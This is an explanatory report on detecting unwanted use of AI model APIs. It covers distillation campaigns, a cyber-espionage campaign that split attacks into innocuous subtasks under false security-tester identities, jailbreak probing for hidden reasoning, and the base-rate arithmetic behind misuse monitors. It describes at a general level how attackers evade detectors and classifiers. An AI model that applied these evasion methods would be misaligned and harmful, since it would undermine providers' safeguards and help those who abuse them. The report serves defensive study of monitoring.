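# Why it is hard to tell benign from adversarial use of an AI model's API

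## Three kinds of unwanted use and what a provider can see

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. These providers want to serve honest customers and stop three kinds of unwanted use: copying the model, using it to cause harm, and getting around its refusals. Unwanted requests often look just like wanted ones, so providers have to sort a very large amount of traffic on incomplete evidence, and the people they are trying to stop know about the sorting and adjust to it.

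In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI laboratories had used Claude's answers to improve their own models. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy resellers, businesses that sell access through accounts they control, which hides the real users. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

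Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt from this traffic. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data, with fully explained reasoning. A bank or a marketing agency might send the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

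A larger case followed within months. In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives a total of over 151 million exchanges for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap only in part, so the published figures do not show how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was older traffic that Anthropic recognised late.

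Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations, breaking into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, and then spent ten days mapping the operation.

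### Distillation, misuse and jailbreaks

Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do it openly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, and OpenAI, which offers distillation tools to its business customers. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it without permission from the other model's developer.

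Published definitions of unwanted distillation differ in scope. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, and CNAS limits "adversarial distillation" to work that benefits a foreign adversary. A small American start-up that quietly and systematically trained its model on Claude's answers would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's, and probably not Anthropic's. The choice of definition therefore determines which flagged accounts count as correct detections and which as false positives.

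The requests themselves don't reveal the distinction either. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual methods, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, having the model grade other answers, and generating training examples in bulk, and acknowledges that each has benign uses. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, attributes the difference to the intent to extract capabilities against the provider's terms, but an API request doesn't record intent.

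Misuse is the use of a model to cause harm that the provider's rules forbid, such as a cyberattack or fraud. It can occur without any request that looks harmful. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio using Claude to power more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of over 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and at least 25,000 people talked to the personas within two weeks. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the scheme for charging the victims was visible in any single exchange.

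In some scientific work, even a full record of the conversation does not show whether the use is benign. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The same atlas could help someone design incapacitating agents. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields like this one. It relies on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) elsewhere, but concludes that in these fields they cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm.

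A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak, and not every jailbreak is misuse. The dating studio could run its scheme on what looked like ordinary role-play, while a safety researcher who probes a model's refusals may jailbreak it and harm nobody. In the espionage case, Anthropic used the word for the operators' false identity and small tasks together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, use it only for eliciting forbidden content directly. A person who divides a harmful task into innocent-looking requests may never receive a forbidden answer, because the harm appears only when the answers are combined. The narrower usage is more helpful for detection because it separates cases in which the provider could in principle find the offence in one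 exchange from split tasks, in which no single exchange may contain an offence.

Distillers also use jailbreaks. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, partly because the full text is valuable training material. One laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests to try different ways of getting the full text. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

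### What reaches the provider and what does not

CNAS sorts a provider's evidence into four groups. Prompt signals are the text of the request and of the model's output. Identity signals include the email address, payment card, billing address and age of the account. Network signals include the request's IP address, whether that address belongs to a home or a company, and whether it matches the country in which the customer registered. Behavioural signals are patterns of use over time, such as volume, templates that recur across accounts, and a sudden move to a newly released model.

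The campaigns of February 2026 left traces in several of these groups. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated rhythms. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI also examines content, using machine learning and human reviewers to spot customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds commercial signs, advising providers to compare usage with the subscription price and to watch for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. All of these signs are useful evidence, but each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a start-up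 that opens its account on the day its product launches will also reach its limit immediately.

The provider cannot observe a customer's purpose or what happens to an answer after delivery, and the text of a request may reveal neither. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers believed they were using Kimi. Because their questions were genuine, a classifier that looked for artificial, training-style prompts would have found little to flag.

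An account also doesn't reliably correspond to one person. When Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, it found that a reseller was relaying messages through the account for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. A provider can just as easily mistake one customer for many, since one laboratory may be behind thousands of accounts that appear unrelated.

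Finally, a provider cannot see what happens on other companies' systems, so the part of a project it does see may look harmless by itself. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Routing services, which pass requests on to whichever model suits the customer, can replace the customer's credentials with their own and spread one customer's work over several companies. The three security agencies state that Chinese companies distribute their operations in this way to avoid detection at any single point. The practice is not limited to distillers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a growing number of malicious actors appear to use several companies' models for one project, including a probably Russian influence operation that used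 ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators.

### The shared problem

A provider has to make the same decisions for every kind of abuse. It picks a unit to judge, which may be a request, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. It computes a suspicion score for each unit, sets a threshold, and acts on the units whose scores reach it, after which the opponent responds.

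Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give this an exact form for conversations with an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as email or a web browser. A monitor in their scheme has a view (the part of the record it reads), a cadence (the messages at which it makes a judgement) and a function that returns a score, from 1 to 10 in their tests. Write *t*\* for the first message at which the score reaches the threshold θ, with *t*\* = ∞ if that never happens. The provider chooses the monitor and the threshold so as to

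maximise P(*t*\* ∈ *W* | harmful), subject to P(*t*\* < ∞ | benign) ≤ α.

The monitor should flag as many harmful conversations as possible during the "harm window" *W*, while flagging no more than a share α of the benign ones. The window runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example from Pramod and his co-authors, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work in which nothing had yet gone wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data had left. They set α at 0.1, which lets the monitor flag up to one benign conversation in ten. That rate is workable for comparing monitors in a laboratory but very high for a service with many honest users.

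How much evidence a detector has depends on whether it scores single accounts or groups of accounts. Anthropic's February figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports a much lower rate at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 July 2026, the company observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern of extraction, an average of four each, and by 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A detector would have had almost nothing to work with if it had judged the 4,000 accounts one by one instead of pooling their prompts.

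Anthropic in effect uses two thresholds for acting on a score. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to an illicit campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. On weaker signs, such as apparent resale or a login from an unsupported country, it can ask users to verify their identity and ban those who fail.

Adversarial users tend to adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. But its staff switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which they judged less well protected.

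### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well a detector performs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are adversarial, and that its detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign accounts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are adversarial (here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent). The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial accounts that the detector flags (90 in 100, or 90 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of benign accounts that it flags (99 in 9,900, or 1 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are adversarial (90 in 189, or about 48 per cent). Precision depends on the base rate as well as the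 detector, and falls as abuse gets rarer.

Pramod and co-authors point out that misuse, though rare in practice, is common in a benchmark built to study it. In the main part of their collection of split tasks, 582 of 1,165 conversations are harmful. They therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate instead of the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases.

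A false positive rate also means little without its unit, such as requests or accounts. If a detector wrongly flags one benign request in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of flagging an honest customer at least once over a thousand requests. Its false positive rate is therefore 0.1 per cent for requests and about 63 per cent for accounts of that size.

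In practice, a provider can fill in only part of such a table. It knows how many accounts it flagged and how many it did not. It has to investigate to learn how many in each group were adversarial, and it has little reason to investigate accounts that it did not flag. Anthropic's February 2026 report does not give Claude's total traffic or the number of honest accounts banned by mistake, so outsiders cannot calculate a base rate, a false positive rate or a precision from it. CNAS thinks the true volume of adversarial distillation is likely far larger than the disclosed campaigns. That is plausible, but it depends on traffic that nobody has identified.

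### Where the three tasks part

Distillation, misuse and jailbreaks fit the same scheme, but they make very different demands on it.

| | Distillation | Misuse | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges needed | Usually very many: over 150,000 for DeepSeek, over 151 million for Alibaba | From one to millions | One success, often after many attempts |
| Harm from a single miss | Close to nothing for one exchange | From slight to catastrophic | Depends on the answer that the model releases |
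| Can one request reveal intent? | Rarely | Sometimes, but seldom in split tasks or dual-use science | Often, when the attempt shows in the text |
| How late the provider learns the truth | Weeks or months, sometimes never | When an investigator or a victim uncovers the harm, sometimes never | Often at once, from the answer itself |

The size of the reported campaigns does not establish how many exchanges a distiller needs. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges of February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the set of worked examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model held just 6.4 billion tokens. At Lambert's ratio, a set of that size would take between 260,000 and 680,000 exchanges. MiniMax made about four fifths of the February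 exchanges, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than its own R1 set. CNAS's argument that the total would far exceed the R1 set even when split among the three laboratories therefore does not hold for DeepSeek's share. Anthropic's own research also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A provider therefore cannot assume that every distiller will be as easy to notice as Alibaba.

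Because each exchange in distillation does little harm by itself, a provider can let thousands of suspect requests through while it gathers evidence and still keep the laboratory from getting most of what it wants. When someone asks for help making a weapon, a single wrong decision may allow all of the harm, so waiting for a pattern to form is much riskier.

Some kinds of misuse also take longer to confirm than others. After a jailbreak, a reviewer can read the answer and see whether the model gave forbidden help. Proof of distillation is usually in another company's training data. Anthropic was unusually lucky with MiniMax, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could check the campaign's timing against a public product roadmap. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but, as Johnson notes,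 it published no technical evidence. Outsiders have to take such labels largely on trust. The provider is only somewhat better off, because it often labels an account adversarial from the same signals that flagged it. A detection rate computed against those labels leaves out every campaign the signals missed.

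## Why most alarms are false when abuse is rare

In the invented example of 10,000 accounts, one account in a hundred was adversarial and about half of the detector's flags were wrong. When abuse is much rarer, false alarms can outnumber true ones by ten to one or more, even with a better detector.

### From error rates to precision

Write π for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. A share π*d* of all cases is adversarial and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is benign and flagged. Precision is the adversarial part of everything flagged:

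precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning back from a piece of evidence to its likely cause.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider receives 100 million requests a day and that 1 in 10,000 is adversarial. Its detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, both per request. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 adversarial requests, and 99,990 of the 99,990,000 benign ones. Precision is 9,000 / 108,990, or about 8 per cent, so eleven alarms in twelve concern honest requests. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

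| Base rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

When the rate of abuse is 1 in 10,000, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.009 per cent, roughly one-eleventh of the rate assumed, to get as many true alarms as false ones. Detecting all the abuse would raise precision only from 8 to 9 per cent, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it to 47 per cent.

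A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a request is adversarial by *d*/*f*, here 900. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 11. Whether that is high enough depends on what the provider does next, since a silent second check harms an honest customer much less than a ban does.

Some abuse isn't rare when counted by requests. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be 3 per cent of the traffic in the illustration. At that base rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 97 per cent. The difficulty there is catching the abuse, because a distiller's requests look like ordinary work and a detector that reads them one at a time is unlikely to recognise nine in ten. The base-rate problem is worst for abuse that takes few requests and does great harm, such as an attempt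 to get help with a weapon.

### Axelsson's argument and the analysts' experience

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66 per cent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be about 2 per cent. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He advised judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to find.

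He then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that flagged anything unusual had false positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that matched known attacks came close to the target, but he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks.

The argument depends on numbers that Axelsson openly assumed. He had no measured base rate, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. He assumed that an officer could cope if about half of all alarms were false. He thought this was generous, because studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most people would have lost faith in the alarm by that point. He also stressed that nobody had proved that detectors could not meet this standard. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review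 in Cybersecurity*, still found no clear understanding in the field of what a low false alarm rate is.

Researchers often test newer detectors on data full of attacks, which makes the detectors' alerts look more reliable than they would be when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over or that behave abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. In their own experiment, about half the test sessions contained an attack, and one simple detector was right in about four alerts out of five. If only 2 per cent of sessions contained an attack, the same error rates would make 7.6 per cent of its alerts correct, or about twelve false alerts for every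 true one. If 0.1 per cent did, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

Security teams have faced such ratios for years. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Of these, 1,114 (0.01 per cent) came from successful attacks, 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24 per cent.

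A benign trigger is a false alarm set off by legitimate activity that does match the detector's rule. Such alarms complicate Axelsson's picture, which treats a false alarm as the detector's mistake. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. One analyst put the share of false alarms at 99 per cent, which gave the paper its title, and the interviews suggest that most of these were benign triggers. One centre had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. An AI provider faces the same difficulty when a hired security tester asks a model to look for weaknesses in a client's network. The request should match a rule against hacking, and the provider can tell that it is legitimate only by knowing about the customer.

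Loose use of the term "false positive" may also explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found the opposite, that staff did not see false positives as a significant problem. An analyst who thinks the tool is working correctly when it flags benign activity may report few false positives and still spend most of the day closing alerts.

Staff who receive too many alarms can fail to act on a real one. In 2013 a newly installed tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that was stealing customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms.

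### Requests, conversations, accounts and windows

If errors are independent and each benign request has a probability *f* of being falsely flagged, a customer who sends *n* benign requests has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of at least one false flag. When *f* is 0.1 per cent, this risk is about 1 per cent for 10 requests, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000, and a false flag is almost certain for 10,000. To keep the risk at 1 per cent for a customer who sends 1,000 requests, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.001 per cent per request.

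False flags tend to cluster, because a customer whose honest work triggers one today will probably trigger another tomorrow. Imagine a million honest accounts that send 1,000 requests each and receive a million false flags in total. The false positive rate per request is 0.1 per cent, however those flags are distributed. The rate per account is also 0.1 per cent if all the flags fall on 1,000 toxicology laboratories whose requests all look suspicious, but it is 100 per cent if every account receives one flag. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the false flags are distributed among accounts.

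Checking accounts repeatedly increases the share of benign accounts that are wrongly flagged at least once. A detector that checks every account once an hour makes 720 checks per account in a 30-day month. If each check wrongly flags a benign account 0.1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the detector would flag about half of all benign accounts at least once that month.

The false-alarm rate for conversations depends heavily on their length and on how often the detector makes a judgement. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's internal signals throughout a coding session. The monitor flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 benign sessions, even though the longest ran to 1.02 million tokens and gave it many opportunities for a false alert. Classifiers that judged each finished session once flagged even fewer,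 but the two rates are not directly comparable because a monitor that can interrupt at any moment has far more chances to be wrong.

The other quantities also change with the unit. If the illustration's 10,000 adversarial requests came from 2,500 accounts with four requests each, the base rate per account would be 250 times higher than if they came from 10 accounts with 1,000 each. Axelsson noticed this "unit of analysis" problem and set it aside by fixing his unit at ten log records.

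One break-in in Illinois shows how much the choice matters. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server through a user account that had no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines. An analyst blocked the server about three and a half hours after the attacker got in. The incident set off 1,101 alerts. Yang and colleagues linked only 1,114 alerts to successful attacks in the whole 20-month period, so a detection rate computed per alert would mostly describe this one incident. It would also overstate how well the detection worked, since no alert came before or during the break-in itself.

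### A second look at flagged cases

A provider can raise precision by running a slower, more careful check on the requests the detector flags. Suppose this check keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. In the illustration, that leaves 8,100 of the 9,000 true alarms and about 1,000 of the 99,990 false ones. Precision rises from 8 to about 89 per cent, and the check runs on only 109,000 requests a day instead of 100 million. The overall detection rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent, because the check discards some true alarms and cannot recover the 1,000 adversarial requests that the detector missed.

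Real gains are smaller because false alarms are the benign requests that look most like abuse, and whatever made the detector flag them may cause the second check to flag them too. In an experiment by Abbasi and colleagues, benign sessions that are hard to tell from attacks made up 27 per cent of the benign test cases but about 55 per cent of the false alerts, as calculated from the experiment's error rates.

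Suppose that a fifth of the illustration's false alarms come from ambiguous work, such as legitimate security testing, and that the second check wrongly keeps half of these but only 1 per cent of the rest. About 10,800 false alarms then remain alongside the 8,100 true ones, and precision is 43 per cent instead of 89. A provider that measures its second check on ordinary requests will therefore overestimate its precision.

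Human review would not solve the problem at this scale. At five minutes per alarm, 109,000 alarms a day would occupy more than 1,100 people full time. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a field study of twelve employees at a security operations centre, reports that they made correct decisions on real alarms in 83 per cent of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. If reviewers were right about 83 per cent of true alarms and 83 per cent of false ones, precision in the illustration would rise only to about 31 per cent.

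A second check helps most when it errs on different cases from the first. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares a conventional machine-learning detector with language models on simulated money laundering. One language model correctly judged 433 transactions that the conventional detector got wrong, and 410 of these were illicit. The detector correctly judged 2,123 that the language model got wrong, nearly all of them benign. To benefit from these differences, a bank would need a rule for deciding which one to believe before it knows whether a transaction is illicit. For an AI provider, the natural way to get different mistakes is to use different evidence, for example by checking payment records when the text of a request has triggered an alarm.

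Another option is to wait for further alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when few users are hackers, someone who triggers a single alarm may still be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker. It analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. But further alarms add less evidence than they seem to if they share a cause, as when the toxicologist triggers the same rule again the next day.

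All such measures work on alarms that already exist. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier research in which unspecific detection rules created much unnecessary work for analysts. It also cites criticism of automated alert sorting as an "end of pipe" solution. By that reasoning, a provider should make the original detector more specific before adding more filters after it.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

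The illustration simply assumed that 1 request in 10,000 was adversarial. A real provider sees only *m*, the share of requests that its detector flags, which mixes true and false alarms: *m* = *d*π + *f*(1 − π). If it knew both error rates, it could solve for the base rate:

π = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at the image-sharing company Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1 per cent of views break a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of the acceptable views as violations, about half of the views it labels as violations are acceptable.

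When abuse is rare, the correction is extremely sensitive to the false positive rate, *f*. In the illustration, *m* is 0.109 per cent, and the correct error rates yield a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A provider that believed *f* was 0.09 per cent instead of 0.1 would estimate 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate. If it believed *f* was 0.11 per cent, its estimate would be negative.

Providers are unlikely to know *f* that accurately, because it changes with the honest traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set a jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5 per cent of a curated set of benign prompts (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). On prompts from real users, it flagged between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. The coding monitor's threshold was labelled 5 per cent on validation data, but its rate was lower, at 0.56 per cent.

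Correcting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially, even when the behaviour is fairly common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 per cent of British police incident logs. An adjustment based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0 per cent, though this figure relied on a single reviewer's judgement.

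Providers mostly investigate what they have already flagged, so their investigations reveal little about the abuse they miss. Anthropic's figures for banned accounts show how little can be inferred from enforcement alone. *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its 2026 edition cover the two halves of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
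|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. Abuse may have followed the same pattern, but a change in Anthropic's detectors, thresholds or number of users could also produce these figures. The share of bans overturned, at most about one in 700, doesn't give the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appealed. An honest customer may prefer to open a new account or go to a competitor. The table also omits accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

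Enforcement also changes the behaviour that the provider is trying to measure. Suppose the people sending the adversarial requests in the illustration are banned and return the next day with requests that the detector catches only half the time. True alarms fall from 9,000 to 5,000 while the amount of abuse stays the same, and the provider may conclude that the bans worked. If it then retrains the detector on confirmed cases, most of the training data will be requests that the detector could already recognise. Old identities are also a poor guide to new activity. About three quarters of the attackers' network addresses that the Illinois centre blocked automatically were active on only one day.

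### What tests, audits and tips can estimate

In a red-team test, people hired or invited to attack the system send adversarial requests, and the provider counts how many its detector catches. Because the testers know which requests are theirs, the provider gets an accurate detection rate for the attacks they tried. The test can't measure the base rate of abuse, because the testers decide how much to send, or the false positive rate, because that requires honest traffic. Its detection rate may also overstate how well the detector catches attacks the testers didn't think of. In one of the evaluations that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and co-authors audited, only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

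A random audit can estimate the base rate directly, including abuse the detector missed, because reviewers examine requests whether or not they were flagged. But when abuse is rare, the audit needs a large sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled samples needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the rate of the event. If 1 in 10,000 requests is adversarial, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. For a standard error of 10 per cent of the true rate, the provider needs about 100 adversarial requests in the sample, which means reviewing about a million requests. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1 per cent of the benign requests as adversarial, they would add about 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones, and the audit's estimate would be about 11 times the true base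 rate.

Pinterest reduces the amount of review needed by sampling more heavily from content that its safety models score as risky, then weighting the results so that the estimate still represents everything users saw. Every item viewed that day has some chance of being selected. An AI provider could do the same, but the misses it most wants to find are those with low risk scores. The sample would rarely include one, and when it did, that one case would be weighted so heavily that the estimate would jump.

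An audit also finds only the abuse its reviewers can recognise. Reviewers who sample a million individual requests will find hardly any split tasks or distillation, because neither can be recognised from a single request. To find them, the provider has to sample whole accounts or groups of accounts, which takes far more work per case and still may not establish what the customer intended.

A provider can use tips from victims, other companies or government agencies to estimate how much abuse it catches, because the tips do not depend on its own detector. If outsiders reported 20 campaigns and the provider had already flagged 12 of them, it could estimate its detection rate at 60 per cent, assuming the reported campaigns were typical. The Illinois study allows a similar check, because the centre's investigation reports recorded successful attacks separately from the alert log. Of the 11 attacks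 in the years that both records cover, four could not be detected from the network alerts.

Reported cases are rarely typical, though. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured prevalence of violations, and they point out that some users do not report material they were looking for. A fraud victim may complain without knowing that the fraudster used an AI model, or which one. Distillation may give nobody outside the provider a reason to complain. Even Moonshot's customers had nothing to report, because they did not know they were receiving Claude's answers.

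## The case for judging each request by its content

Audits and tips reach a provider after the model has answered, but a classifier that reads each request, and the answer as the model writes it, can act before the customer receives anything useful. The case for these classifiers rests on requests that almost no honest customer sends, such as one for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent in quantity. A provider can refuse these without knowing who is asking. A reseller gains nothing from having 20,000 accounts, because the classifier applies the same test to all of them.

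Requests like these can also ease the base-rate problem. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a chemical weapon, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them. If it wrongly flags one honest request in ten million, nine in ten of its flags are correct, but if it wrongly flags one in 2,000, only about one flag in 560 is correct. The approach therefore depends on how well a classifier can separate forbidden text from honest work.

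In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier doesn't have to stop every bad answer, because someone without scientific training who wants to build a weapon needs accurate, detailed help with many steps. The main danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field.

They illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with full help from an unguarded model, and 50 per cent of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60 per cent of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8 per cent (0.95^50) to about 2 in a million (0.77^50),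 a factor of roughly 36,000.

That figure holds only if one failed step ends the project. If the person notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, the chances become 88 and 7 per cent, a reduction of only about 13 times. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors. Partial protection still adds up over many steps, but we can't tell from their model by how much.

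### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled agents. It allows school chemistry, laboratory safety and the properties of household products. Developers edit the list and retrain the classifier to cover a new danger.

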